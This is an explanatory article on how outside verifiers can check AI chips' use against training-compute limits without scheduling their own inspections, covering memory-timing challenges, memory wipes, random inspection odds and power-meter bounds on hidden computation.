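# Verifying AI compute and training runs when verifiers cannot schedule their own inspections

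## What does it mean to verify AI compute without scheduling inspections?

AI compute verification means checking, from outside, what a developer's chips have been doing. It becomes necessary when a law or treaty limits the training of AI models, because the regulator or rival state that wants the limit kept does not know what the developer has run. Nuclear arms control dealt with a similar problem partly by sending inspectors, and some proposals for AI would do the same. Much recent research, though, assumes a verifier that cannot choose the day of a visit or run its own tests on the machines. Such a verifier has to rely on evidence from the machines' ordinary use: the power they draw, the data they exchange, and their logs.

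### Training, inference and the counting of operations

An AI chip, also called a GPU or an accelerator, is a processor that does a very large number of multiplications and additions at once. A model is a large set of numbers, called weights, and the same chips handle its two main uses, inference and training. In inference, the chip multiplies input data through the weights of a finished model to produce an answer. Training changes the weights. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) divides a training step into a forward pass, which is the same kind of calculation as inference; a backward pass, which works out how each weight contributed to the error; and an optimizer update, which adjusts the weights. Inference has only the forward pass. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) puts the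 backward pass at about twice the computation of the forward pass, so a training step takes roughly three times as much computation as running the same data through the model once.

In a large training run, the chips take each step together, then exchange results before starting the next. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a cycle of about a second, with high power while the chips calculate and lower power while they communicate. Inference has no such shared cycle, because requests arrive and finish at irregular times.

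The usual unit of computation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: roughly, one addition or multiplication on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. The EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, has the broader wording "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". To get the total for a job, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a simple product:

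FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips reach in practice. If a cluster has 1,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second (about that of NVIDIA's H100, a common data-centre chip), and runs at 40% utilisation, it performs 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, or about 3.5 × 10²² per day. The cluster draws about one megawatt while running, according to the estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026).

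Several rules set thresholds on this count. The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives a threshold of 10²⁵ operations of cumulative training compute, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities. The United States required reporting at 10²⁶ from October 2023 until the government rescinded the underlying executive order in January 2025. California's 2025 law on frontier models also uses 10²⁶ and, according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original run. The 1,000-chip cluster would need about 290 days to reach the European threshold and nearly eight years to reach the American one. Ten thousand such chips would pass the European threshold in a month.

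One reason to count operations is that training compute loosely tracks capability. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, calls it an indicator of what a model can do, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say more guardedly that the size of a training run is "sometimes a proxy for risk". The other reason is that chips are physical objects that somebody can count and locate, whereas data and algorithms fit on a disk. However, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, concede that a rule against training above some number of operations may miss the harm it was written to prevent, and that better algorithms get more capability out of the same count every year.

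These rules count training compute cumulatively, so watching for a single enormous run is not enough. They also exclude other uses of compute, so a verifier learns little from knowing only that 1,000 chips were busy.

### What the verifier needs to establish

The operator is the company or state that runs the monitored chips, and the verifier is the outside party that checks whether the operator follows the rules. (Many papers, following computer security, call the operator the "Prover".) Shavit considers two settings. In one, a government oversees companies within its borders and can back its rules with civil and criminal penalties. In the other, states check each other, or an international body checks them all. In both, he treats the operator as a "covert adversary", one that may gain from breaking the rules but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. This demanding assumption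 rules out any evidence that relies on the operator's good faith.

The process begins with a declaration, the operator's statement of the work that its chips ran. Suppose the operator of the 1,000-chip cluster declares that the cluster spent June serving a chatbot. The verifier then has to test whether the chips ran the declared work and whether they ran anything else. The second is usually harder to test because it requires accounting for every hour of every chip.

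An example illustrates the second claim. A thousand chips have 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verifier can confirm 650,000 of them, 70,000 remain, enough for about 10²³ operations at 40% utilisation. That is 1% of the European threshold, but the operator may have other clusters and could also use spare hours in other months. Scher and Thiergart call this kind of argument "compute accounting". The operator keeps a registry of what its chips did, the verifier checks it, and together they show that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. The argument works only if the first claim also holds, because an operator that overstates its declared work has spare chip-hours that the registry doesn't show.

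Baker and colleagues, in a working paper for the research organisation RAND that draws on 18 expert interviews, place these two claims in a larger scheme of four subgoals:

- **1.A:** the operator's declared uses of compute are accurate.
- **1.B:** the declared uses, if accurate, comply with the rules.
- **2.A:** known clusters have no large undeclared uses.
- **2.B:** no large undeclared clusters exist.

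If all four subgoals are met, no large-scale violation can have taken place, because every large use of chips was declared and permitted. An operator that wants to cheat will do so where detection is least likely, so the overall chance of catching it is roughly the chance at the weakest subgoal. Baker and colleagues note an exception for small violations spread over several subgoals. Subgoal 1.A covers the claim that declared work ran, and 2.A covers the claim that nothing else ran. Even a perfect power meter on a declared building does not help with 2.B.

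Their scheme covers only "large-scale" use, meaning thousands of high-end chips over several months. A 1,000-chip cluster alone falls a little short of that, but it may still need monitoring because Scher and Thiergart warn that several modest sites could share one large training run.

### Three questions to ask of any check

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts methods by the permission they need: some a state can use alone, such as satellite images, some require the inspected state's approval, and some require rules about chip design. Baker and colleagues sort them by where the evidence comes from, which may be the chip, a device beside it, or the staff. Neither scheme isolates the problem of a verifier that cannot choose when to inspect. Three questions work better for that problem: who chooses when a check happens, who controls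 the sensor, and whether the check puts anything into the machine.

In an active check, the verifier chooses both the timing and the content of the test. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) explore one such check in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*. On the 1,000-chip cluster, the verifier would send chips a calculation built from fresh random numbers, at times the operator cannot predict, and measure how long the answers take. A chip busy with other work tends to answer late. Monfared and colleagues present these timings as heuristic indicators, not as proof.

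Passive monitoring means observing signals that normal operation produces anyway. For the same cluster, the verifier could clamp a power meter on the cable that feeds the building and check the readings for the once-a-second pattern that training produces. Kimpson and colleagues study this arrangement, so far on simulated power data. The meter runs continuously, so nobody chooses when to measure, and the verifier doesn't run any task on the chips.

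In a retrospective check, equipment records evidence during normal operation, and the verifier decides later which parts to examine. In Shavit's proposal, protected software on each chip would occasionally save a copy of the weights in its memory, while the operator keeps a transcript of every training run. Months later, the verifier would take a random sample of the 1,000 chips and check that the transcripts lead to the saved weights. This gives a verifier that had no say over timing some of the advantage of surprise, because the operator does not learn which chips the verifier will pick until after the record is fixed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies the same idea to network traffic, which a device at the data centre's outside link would capture for later examination.

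A passive method can still be untrustworthy or intrusive, because the answers to the three questions vary independently.

| Check on the cluster | Who chooses the moment? | Who controls the sensor? | Does a task enter the chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed calculations (Monfared and colleagues) | Verifier | Verifier, whose clock does the measuring | Yes |
| Power meter on the supply cable (Kimpson and colleagues) | Nobody, it runs continuously | Verifier | No |
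| Chip telemetry (Rahman and Tajdari) | Nobody, it runs continuously | Operator, unless special hardware protects the readings | No |
| Saved weights (Shavit) | Verifier, afterwards | Operator's own chips, running protected software | No |

Telemetry consists of readings that a chip produces about itself. Rahman and Tajdari use nine counters that are standard on NVIDIA chips, including power, temperature and memory use. They collect the readings passively, once a second, without slowing the work. But the readings pass through hardware and software that the operator controls, and Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an operator could supply false ones. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that if the operator owns the machines, their results depend on hardware that stops it from switching off the counters, altering the values or feeding in invented data. The problem is mostly absent when the suspect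 is a customer renting chips from a cloud company, because the cloud company controls the underlying machine.

Conversely, the timed calculations intrude on the machine, but Monfared and colleagues designed them for a verifier who trusts neither the chip nor its host computer.

Passive methods can also require a lot of access. Gargiulo and Kulp's instrument is a current probe around the power cables of a single chip. It belongs to the verifier and bypasses the operator's software, but someone has to open the server to install it, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect that the regulator would probably have to monitor it continuously on site.

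### Why the verifier may not get to choose the moment

Most passive and retrospective methods therefore need some cooperation, if only to install the equipment. After that, the verifier considered here cannot decide on its own authority when to come in or what to run. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technical methods that are still unfinished, so a verifier without it lacks the option that is closest to ready.

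The plainest obstacle is legal, because a duty to report a training run does not by itself give anyone a right to enter the building. Wasil and colleagues class data-centre inspections among the methods that need the approval of the state under suspicion. That state may refuse on grounds of sovereignty, and more readily when relations are bad. States do sometimes agree, however. Shavit recalls that Russia allowed random American inspections of its missiles under the START treaties, in exchange for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits. But a data centre, unlike a missile, may serve many purposes on the same day, and some of them may be secret. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume that intelligence agencies and militaries will use AI for secret work that a treaty may have to cover. They describe a trade-off in which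 the openness that proves compliance also makes a state feel less secure.

AI companies have a similar commercial worry. Their core property is their model weights and training methods, and an inspector who can run any test may take some of it. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the test's output to as little as a pass or fail. They also consider showing the operator the test in advance, but note that this would make cheating easier.

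Verification also takes machine time and power. Monfared and colleagues acknowledge that some of their timed puzzles add considerable power use and heat. Kimpson and colleagues note that every training step waits for the slowest chip, so a test that occupies one chip in a 1,000-chip run can hold up the other 999. Close monitoring can also slow a job. Rahman and Tajdari cite a scheme whose profiling software adds 1,200–5,300% to running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours, a delay no operator would accept for long on a production cluster.

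The last obstacle affects even a verifier with a firm legal right to visit. If the operator must open the door, book the machine time or clear the inspector for entry, it learns the date and can stop or move prohibited work before then. The inspector may see little difference that day between an honest operator and a dishonest one. The verifier therefore needs a test that comes without notice and that the operator cannot distinguish from ordinary work.

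## What can a verifier learn from tests that it times itself?

If a verifier can test the chips whenever it likes, an operator doing prohibited work must be ready for a test at every moment of the run. A verifier that cannot choose when to test cannot apply that pressure. How much it loses depends on what the tests could have found, and the evidence on this is uneven. Some laboratory results support electronic tests of a chip's memory, while the case for surprise visits rests on arms-control practice and simple arithmetic.

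### A memory test at a random moment

A chip can run a large model at useful speed only if the weights sit in its own high-bandwidth memory, which it reads far faster than the server's main memory. Monfared and colleagues base a test on this difference. The verifier fills most of the chip's memory with its own data. An operator that wants to load a large model has to move that data out, and the chip then takes longer to answer questions about it. The test has five steps:

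1. The verifier loads a large block of random data into the chip's memory. Random data does not compress, so the block takes up its full size.
2. The verifier waits for a random time. The prototype draws each wait evenly from the range of 0 to 120 seconds, so the next challenge comes after a minute on average and after two minutes at most.
3. The verifier sends the chip fresh random numbers, so the operator cannot prepare the answer in advance.
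4. The chip mixes these numbers with the stored block and runs Argon2id, a hash function that needs a lot of memory. Each stage of the calculation determines which data the chip must read next, which prevents it from fetching the data early.
5. The chip returns one short hash. The verifier checks that the hash is correct and that it arrived in time.

A wrong hash means the data is no longer intact. A correct hash that arrives late suggests the chip had to fetch the data from somewhere slower. The extra delay is roughly the amount fetched divided by the bandwidth of the connection.

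Monfared and colleagues tried this on an H100 with a 60 GB block. Across 550 measurements, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the block was in the server's main memory than when it was in the chip's memory. They then ran language models on the same chip. The largest, Qwen2.5-72B, did not fit beside the block and pushed part of it into main memory, which visibly slowed the answers. The gap remained when the challenges came from a remote machine, and when software read through the data shortly before the test to speed up the answer.

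An H100 usually has 80 GB of memory, so the 60 GB block took up three-quarters of it. A quick answer shows only that no other work occupied those 60 GB at that moment. A smaller job could still have been running in the remaining 20 GB, and the verifier cannot tell from the timing whether that job was training or inference.

The test is also awkward for an honest operator. If the 1,000-chip cluster really serves a chatbot, it needs most of its memory for that. Monfared and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the block in place while running a large model makes the model much slower. They see this as a built-in deterrent, which is reasonable where the rules forbid large models, but it also slows operators who are allowed to run them. The test therefore suits chips that the operator has declared idle much better than those declared busy.

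The answer also does not identify the chip that computed it. Monfared and colleagues add a fingerprint based on tiny rounding differences, which vary between chip models but not between two chips of the same model. They consider this limitation acceptable for their purposes, but it matters more in a hall of 1,000 identical H100s. There, the verifier learns little about any particular chip from a correct answer unless it tests the neighbouring chips at the same time.

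### Tests that never stop

A verifier can test a chip continuously instead of surprising the operator. Monfared and colleagues compare three ways to do this. In each, the verifier sends the chip one puzzle after another, times the answers, and accepts the chip if the average time stays below a limit.

The proof-of-work puzzle, familiar from cryptocurrencies, makes the chip try inputs until one gives a hash below a target. Solving times depend heavily on luck and follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so a single slow answer is weak evidence. Monfared and colleagues recommend about 20 or more solutions per decision, and at 20 the average still has a standard error of about 22%. The delay puzzle makes the chip square a large number repeatedly. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra processors cannot shorten the chain, and solving times vary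 much less. The matrix puzzle uses the chip's tensor cores, the circuits that do over 90% of the arithmetic in language models, so the kind of work a verifier cares about affects it most directly.

On an older NVIDIA T4 chip, a 2 GB language model slowed the proof-of-work puzzle moderately and a 9 GB model slowed it more. The signal is therefore real. But it comes at a price, which Monfared and colleagues measured by running each method for ten minutes alongside language models:

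| Method | Time to detect | Power | Memory | Speed of the honest work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-work puzzles | Slow, needs many answers | Clearly higher | Significant | Noticeable loss |
| Delay puzzles | Medium | Clearly higher | Significant | Noticeable loss |
| Random-timed memory test | Almost immediate | Negligible increase | Very large, by design | Negligible loss |

The matrix puzzles also raised power and memory use and were slow to detect anything. The memory test did better on power and speed because it ran only about ten times in the ten minutes. In effect, the operator gives up computation to the continuous puzzles and memory to the random-timed test.

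A verifier can make the puzzles harder so that they use more of the chip's capacity. At the extreme, the chip can do nothing else, which is good evidence that it isn't training a model but also makes it useless to its owner.

### Pinging and wiping memory

Cankaya's working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, defines a memory challenge more broadly, as a timed question about the information a machine holds. Such a "ping" does not have to fill the memory. If the operator has declared that a server runs a certain chatbot, the verifier could request random pieces of the chatbot's weights. Quick, correct answers would be evidence that the server holds the declared model. To keep the weights secret, the verifier could receive only hashes of the answers.

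Pinging does not displace the honest work, but it cannot rule out a second model in the remaining memory. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, pinging helps show that a declaration is accurate but does little to show that the cluster has no undeclared uses.

The verifier also has to be able to tell from the timing where the data is. A server reads its own main memory in about 70–200 nanoseconds, according to Cankaya, while a request to another server takes 1–2 microseconds. Timing noise on a well-tuned connection is at most a few hundred nanoseconds, so the verifier should be able to detect the difference. But Cankaya knows of no demonstration over a network, and expects a probe at every server to be expensive.

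To rule out a hidden model, the verifier has to account for all of the machine's memory, which a memory wipe attempts to do. The machine overwrites its memory with data that the verifier specifies, then returns randomly chosen pieces to show that it stored the data. This is called a proof of secure erasure. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) traces the first software version to Perito and Tsudik in 2010 and notes that every such protocol up to 2019 assumed an isolated device, with no outside help during the test. That assumption is hard to defend in a data centre, where fast links connect each machine to thousands of others. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024) presents three protocols that don't need this assumption, with proofs that the device erases all but a small part of its memory.

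*Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, reports that the engineering firm Amodo Design has begun to try one of these designs on data-centre hardware. Amodo sends the machine a short seed from which it generates the data to fill itself. Sending all the data would take two to three hours over a 400-gigabit link, because a full rack holds about 500 terabytes. The machine computes a long series of values, each of them a hash of earlier values, and keeps the ones that would take the most work to recompute. The verifier then requests values from random locations and sets a deadline for each answer.

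The deadline works if

q < γ

where q is the number of hashes that the machine can compute before the deadline and γ is the smallest number it would need to rebuild a missing value. A machine that has discarded a value then cannot recreate it in time. The main processor in Amodo's tests computes 40.9 million hashes per second. With a deadline of one millisecond, q is 40,900, and the design sets γ at 65,536.

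A higher γ makes the wipe slower. If Amodo treated 130 GiB of memory as one large structure, the machine would have to compute more than 2,000 values for each one it kept, which would take about 61 hours. Dividing the memory into smaller structures makes the wipe much faster. From tests on a server with H200 chips, samdorey estimates 43 minutes for one compute tray (a single server) of NVIDIA's GB200 system. That excludes the disks, which are much slower. In a test, a 1-terabyte drive took about an hour and 35 minutes, and the 15 terabytes in a GB200 system could take more than 24 hours.

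The disks determine whether a monthly wipe is a nuisance to the operator or a significant loss of machine time. A 43-minute wipe uses 0.1% of the machine's time, not counting the restart, and a 24-hour wipe uses more than 3%.

The wipe also leaves some memory untouched, because the machine needs an operating system and drivers to carry it out. samdorey expects to get this remainder below 1 GiB, enough for about half a billion weights at two bytes each, which is a very small model by current standards. It is harder to wipe all the connected machines together, but this is necessary because data could otherwise survive on one while the verifier checks another. Network switches also have memory, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

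A wipe is mainly useful as a clean starting point. If the memory holds only the verifier's data and the verifier monitors every link into the machine, an undeclared model has to arrive over a monitored link. Even a perfect wipe does not show what the machine did beforehand, and it destroys a hidden run only if no copy of the weights exists elsewhere.

Much stronger results exist for small devices. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (Doku and Dinda, 2025) checks for malicious software on a small ARM processor by making the processor scan its fast memory in random order. Malicious code that stays in the fast memory changes the result, and code that moves to slower storage adds a small delay to every scan. After 500 scans, which take about ten seconds, the total delay is large enough to detect a single extra instruction with almost no misses and few false alarms. But the memory scanned is only 192 kilobytes,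 roughly 300,000 times smaller than the block on the H100. The verifier also holds the device and times it over a dedicated link, and nobody is likely to have that much control over a rival's data centre.

### How much does surprise add to a visit?

In-person inspections are the simplest case of the timing problem. Wasil and colleagues describe three arrangements for data centres: periodic inspections, permanent on-site inspectors, and challenge inspections made at short notice after a suspicion arises. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can carry out inspections of this last kind. On site, inspectors could compare the chips' serial numbers with the declared inventory, look for signs of tampering, and read activity logs if the chips keep them.

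Suppose that a prohibited run lasts d days of a T-day year. A visit on a random day misses it with probability 1 − d/T. If n visits fall on independently chosen days, the chance that at least one of them coincides with the run is

P = 1 − (1 − d/T)ⁿ

For a 30-day run in a 365-day year, this gives a probability of 29% with 4 visits and 64% with 12. The table adds other run lengths and includes 18 visits because the New START treaty allowed that many each year.

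| Length of run | 4 visits | 12 visits | 18 visits | 52 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7% | 21% | 29% | 63% |
| 30 days | 29% | 64% | 79% | 99% |
| 90 days | 68% | 97% | 99% | over 99.9% |

10,000 H100s need about 30 days to pass the European threshold. About 41,000 could do it in a week, and the chance that any of 12 random visits a year falls during the run would then be only 21%. Random visits therefore work worst against the operators with the most chips. To have a 95% chance of visiting during a 30-day run, the verifier needs 35 visits a year, or about one every ten days.

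These figures assume that an inspector who arrives during the run always recognises it. If the run uses 50 chips in a cluster of 1,000 and inspectors test 20 chips at random on each visit, they have a 64% chance per visit of picking at least one of the 50. Even if the test itself never fails, this lowers the yearly chance of detection with 12 visits from 64% to 48%.

A detection rate well below 100% may still deter cheating. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography that deterrence works when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. That loss has to be about 3.5 times the gain at a 29% detection rate, and about 1.6 times at 64%. Four visits a year may well keep a company honest if it could lose its licence, but may not deter a state that expects a decisive military advantage.

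All of this depends on surprise, because more visits do not help if the operator knows the dates and can pause the run. Twelve visits on fixed monthly dates leave gaps of about 30 days, so a 30-day run might fit between two visits without pausing. Short notice helps only if it is shorter than the time the operator needs to stop the computation, which can be only minutes.

The comparison with nuclear treaties is weaker here. New START inspectors counted warheads on missiles and weapons on bombers, which an operator cannot switch off when inspectors arrive. An announced visit to a data centre is still useful for checking similar physical things, such as the number of chips, the wiring and the seals on the equipment, but it is a poor way to find out what the chips were computing the week before.

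With resident inspectors, the verifier does not need to schedule visits. The earlier START I treaty set a precedent by allowing continuous monitoring of certain facilities. Resident inspectors can protect the verifier's instruments, but they cannot see whether a chip is training a model, so the verifier still needs instruments that can detect training. Wasil and colleagues expect that inspections would need chips with some form of activity log to detect unauthorised training. Cankaya's design gives people a supporting role. The verifier continuously monitors who enters the building, which devices they touch and whether the sensor cables are intact, and inspects individual components only in random checks.

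### The limits of testing on the operator's machines

Electronic tests can be so frequent that their exact timing hardly matters. At one challenge a minute, a chip faces about 43,000 challenges in a 30-day run. But a cluster of 1,000 chips would produce 1.44 million results a day, so even a false-alarm rate of one in a million would lead to about one false accusation a day against an honest operator. Monfared and colleagues have not measured false-alarm or miss rates and leave the choice of thresholds to later work. Even if all 550 of their H100 measurements were free of error, that would show only that the error rate is probably below about 0.5%, and a rate of 0.5% would produce more than 7,000 false alarms a day in the same cluster. The 350-millisecond gap suggests that the true rate is much lower, but nobody has shown this on a busy production cluster.

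The tests also run on hardware that the operator owns and may have modified. The memory test of Monfared and colleagues works even if the chip gives false readings, but it depends on a correct estimate of how fast the operator's equipment could answer by other means. Amodo's deadline has the same weakness. If the operator has a processor twice as fast as the one in the calculation, q rises to 81,800 and exceeds γ. The verifier can correct for this with a larger γ, which slows the wipe, but only if it knows what equipment is in the building.

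A verifier that controls the machine can also run known prohibited work on it as a positive control, to see whether its monitors raise an alarm. Without such access, it has to estimate the monitors' sensitivity from tests on other machines.

A memory test gives evidence about a chip's memory only at the moment of the test. A challenge every minute comes close to continuous coverage, though it keeps most of the chip's memory reserved the whole time. A monthly wipe is easier for an operator to accept, but it establishes the cluster's state only twelve times a year, so the verifier needs other evidence about the computation in between.

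## How much hidden computation can a power meter rule out?

A power meter could supply some of that evidence, because every operation on a chip uses energy. If the verifier knows how much energy a chip used in June, it can try to work out the most operations the chip could have done, then subtract the declared ones to get the maximum hidden work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, derive a formula for this maximum and measure it on NVIDIA's A100, the generation before the H100. They find that a verifier with only a meter and a check on the number format of the declared work cannot rule out a hidden workload larger than the chip's whole capacity in that format.

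### Why many workloads fit one power reading

The calculation starts from a simple model of a chip's power:

P = r × F + P₀

P is the power in watts, F is the number of operations per second, and r is the energy each operation uses, usually given in picojoules (trillionths of a joule). P₀ is the overhead power, which the chip draws whether or not it is computing.

Suppose the meter shows 300 watts above the overhead. The chip is doing 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second if each takes 1 picojoule, and half as many if each takes 2. The verifier doesn't know r, so it can't tell from the reading which is true.

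Nor can it look r up in a data sheet. A chip spends energy when its transistors switch, and the cost per operation is

r = αCV² / N

where C is the capacitance of the circuits (how much charge they hold per volt), α is the share of it that switches in each clock cycle, V is the supply voltage, and N is the number of operations completed per cycle. The clock speed cancels out, because a faster clock raises the power and the operation rate in the same proportion. But a faster clock usually comes with a higher voltage, which does raise the cost. The operator controls all of this, and an outside meter gives no direct reading of any of it.

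Kimpson and colleagues varied three of these influences on an A100 and took the fourth from device physics:

| What changes | Effect on energy per operation |
|---|---|
| Number format, from 32-bit to 8-bit | 13.5-fold |
| The values of the numbers | 1.88-fold |
| Where the chip fetches the data from | 1.04-fold |
| Supply voltage | about 1.5-fold (estimate) |

The third effect is small only because the test did a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data. Power would probably vary more for work that spends most of its time waiting for memory. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) excludes such work from its power model because power no longer rises linearly with useful computation. Serving a chatbot is often this kind of work, so the A100 figures may overstate how much hidden computation a meter can rule out when the declared work is inference.

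The effect of input values on power draw is perhaps the most surprising, but it has independent support. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) had an A100 repeatedly multiply large matrices of the same size. The chip drew about 239 watts when every entry in a matrix was the same and about 398 watts when the entries were random, although its speed differed by only 4%. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) summarises later tests by Gregersen and colleagues, who found changes in power approaching 40% on an A100 and repeated some of the experiments on an H100.

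There is also good evidence that a chip's power limit affects how much energy a computation uses. Richart, Paolini and colleagues (2026), in *Green500*, ran a standard supercomputing benchmark on 320 H100s at the Swiss university EPFL. When they limited each chip to 450 watts instead of 700, the benchmark used about 20% less energy and ran 11% slower. An operator can change this limit in software.

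Baker and colleagues anticipated the difficulty in 2025, writing that there is "no simple way" to deduce a chip's rate of computation from such measurements. They expected that a reading might give the verifier only a "menu of options", with one number of operations if the chip was training one model and a different number if it was serving another. The new work quantifies that range.

### What β measures

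Kimpson and colleagues define β as the largest number of hidden operations consistent with the meter reading, divided by the number of operations the machine could do in the same period at full speed in the declared format. If β is 0.2, the verifier cannot rule out hidden work equal to a fifth of the machine's capacity.

The number format matters because chips process shorter numbers faster. An A100 peaks at 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers, so β can exceed 1 if the declared work is 16-bit and the hidden work uses 8-bit integers. The rescinded American order counted such integer operations towards its threshold, but the European rule does not.

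Two things limit the hidden work: the energy that the verifier cannot account for, and the machine time that the declared work leaves free. The formula uses these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| h | Declared operations as a share of the machine's capacity in the declared format |
| r_hi, r_lo | Highest and lowest energy that a declared operation might have cost |
| r_cov | Lowest energy that a hidden operation might cost |
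| b | Uncertainty about the overhead, converted into a share of capacity |
| γ | Peak speed in the hidden work's format divided by peak speed in the declared format |

The first limit is the energy cap. Over any period, the meter's total is the energy used by declared operations, any hidden operations, and overhead. The verifier knows how many operations the operator declared, but an honest operator might have used up to r_hi of energy for each, with overhead at the top of its range. The verifier can therefore raise an alarm only if the total is higher than that.

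If the declared work in fact cost r_lo per operation and the overhead was at the bottom of its range, some of the permitted energy is left over. The leftover is the number of declared operations times (r_hi − r_lo), plus the width of the overhead range, ΔE₀. Dividing by r_cov converts it into hidden operations, and dividing by the machine's capacity, C_max, gives

energy cap = h(r_hi − r_lo) / r_cov + b, where b = ΔE₀ / (r_cov × C_max)

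For the capacity cap, the declared work needs at least a share h of the time, even at full speed. The remaining share, 1 − h, is available for hidden work, which runs γ times as fast:

capacity cap = γ(1 − h)

Hidden work has to fit under both caps, so β is the smaller of the two.

An example with invented numbers has h = 0.5, r_hi = 1.2, r_lo = 0.8 and r_cov = 0.5 picojoules, b = 0.05 and γ = 2. The energy cap is 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.45, and the capacity cap is 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the energy cap is the binding limit and β is 0.45. If the verifier could reduce the width of the declared range from 0.4 to 0.04 picojoules, the energy cap would fall to 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09, with more than half of that coming from the overhead b.

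The operator also chooses h. More declared work means more energy that the verifier cannot account for exactly, but less free time on the machine. In the example with the wide range, β peaks at 0.61 when h is about 0.70, and falls to zero at h = 1 because the machine is full. A cautious verifier therefore has to quote the peak, and the measured bounds below are all peaks.

### What the A100 measurements gave

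To get values for the formula, Kimpson and colleagues ran matrix multiplications on a single A100 in 60 combinations of format, data location and data values. Each 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. With no declared work running, the chip drew between 63 and 96 watts, depending on what it had just been doing. Allowing 5% for sensor error widens this range to 41.2 watts.

To measure the energy used by hidden work, researchers ran a fixed amount of declared work in ten-second windows, added increasing amounts of extra work, and measured how much the total energy rose with each addition. This method excludes the power the chip would have drawn anyway. Of the extra operations, those in 8-bit format used the least energy, at least 0.51 picojoules each.

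Together, these values give β = 1.16 at h = 0.42. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, even one unexplained watt is enough to power hidden work equal to 0.6% of the chip's 16-bit capacity. With no declared work, the formula still gives 0.26, because the verifier cannot tell which idle state the chip is in.

A declared load of 0.42 is typical. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38–43% of peak for the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 on H100s, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for a run on newer B300 chips. Training at 42% of peak normally keeps the chips busy all the time, because much of the shortfall comes from waiting for data. The capacity cap instead assumes that the declared work could have run at peak speed, which would have left the chips free for 58% of the month.

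At the speeds their test programs reached, Kimpson and colleagues could not fit in the hidden work when h was above about 0.24. Below that load, the formula gives at most about 0.77. They don't offer 0.77 as a bound, because an operator may have faster software. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier credit declared work with only the chip-hours it needs when run efficiently. This would close much of the gap, but if the verifier sets the efficiency standard too high, an honest operator with ordinary software won't be able to account for all its chip-hours.

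The bound may also be too high. It assumes that declared and hidden work each use as little energy as possible and that overhead is at its lowest, and perhaps no real machine can achieve all three at once. Kimpson and colleagues therefore looked for a schedule that could hide work in practice. On another A100, they compared pairs of runs with the same declared work and nearly the same total energy, where only one run also contained hidden work. The test raised an alarm if a run used more energy than the honest average plus three standard deviations. At h = 0.216, hidden work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity raised no alarm, compared with the 0.72 that the formula allows.

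The worst case on the A100 therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16 if the measured ranges are wide enough, but they may not be. The researchers could not set the clock speed on the computing platform, and it stayed within about 3% of one value during the measurements of declared work. An operator that can set the clock speed has a wider range of possible energy use, which would raise the upper figure.

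A β of 0.41 is about as many operations as a well-run training job performs on a dedicated chip. However, the hidden operations in the experiment were synthetic calculations, and real training would probably use more energy.

### What the verifier gains from knowing more

Kimpson and colleagues then add restrictions one at a time, keeping the earlier ones. The table's last column applies each β to the 1,000-chip cluster from the earlier sections and shows how long hidden work at that rate would take to reach 10²⁵ operations. These times are only illustrative, because the A100 ratios may not hold for H100s and there is no formula yet for many chips on a shared power supply.

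| Added restriction | Highest β | Time to 10²⁵ hidden operations |
|---|---|---|
| Checked number format of the declared work | 1.16 | about 3 months |
| Re-execution of the declared work, with the clock and data location known | 0.34 | about 11 months |
| Hidden work limited to two measured AI workloads | 0.071 | about 4½ years |
| Overhead limited to that of a chip in use | 0.059 | about 5½ years |

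Even the 1.16 figure requires the verifier to confirm the format, which a power meter alone cannot do. Without that confirmation, a declared operation might have used anywhere from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules, a 25-fold range.

Of the steps that give the verifier new information, re-execution lowers β the most. The verifier reruns the declared work on its own hardware with the same data and measures the energy used, so it no longer has to allow for every set of numbers the operator might have used. The remaining uncertainty comes from the difference between the two sets of hardware, which Kimpson and colleagues assume to be 0.05 picojoules per operation. Using this figure instead of the measured range of 1.09 picojoules brings β down to 0.34.

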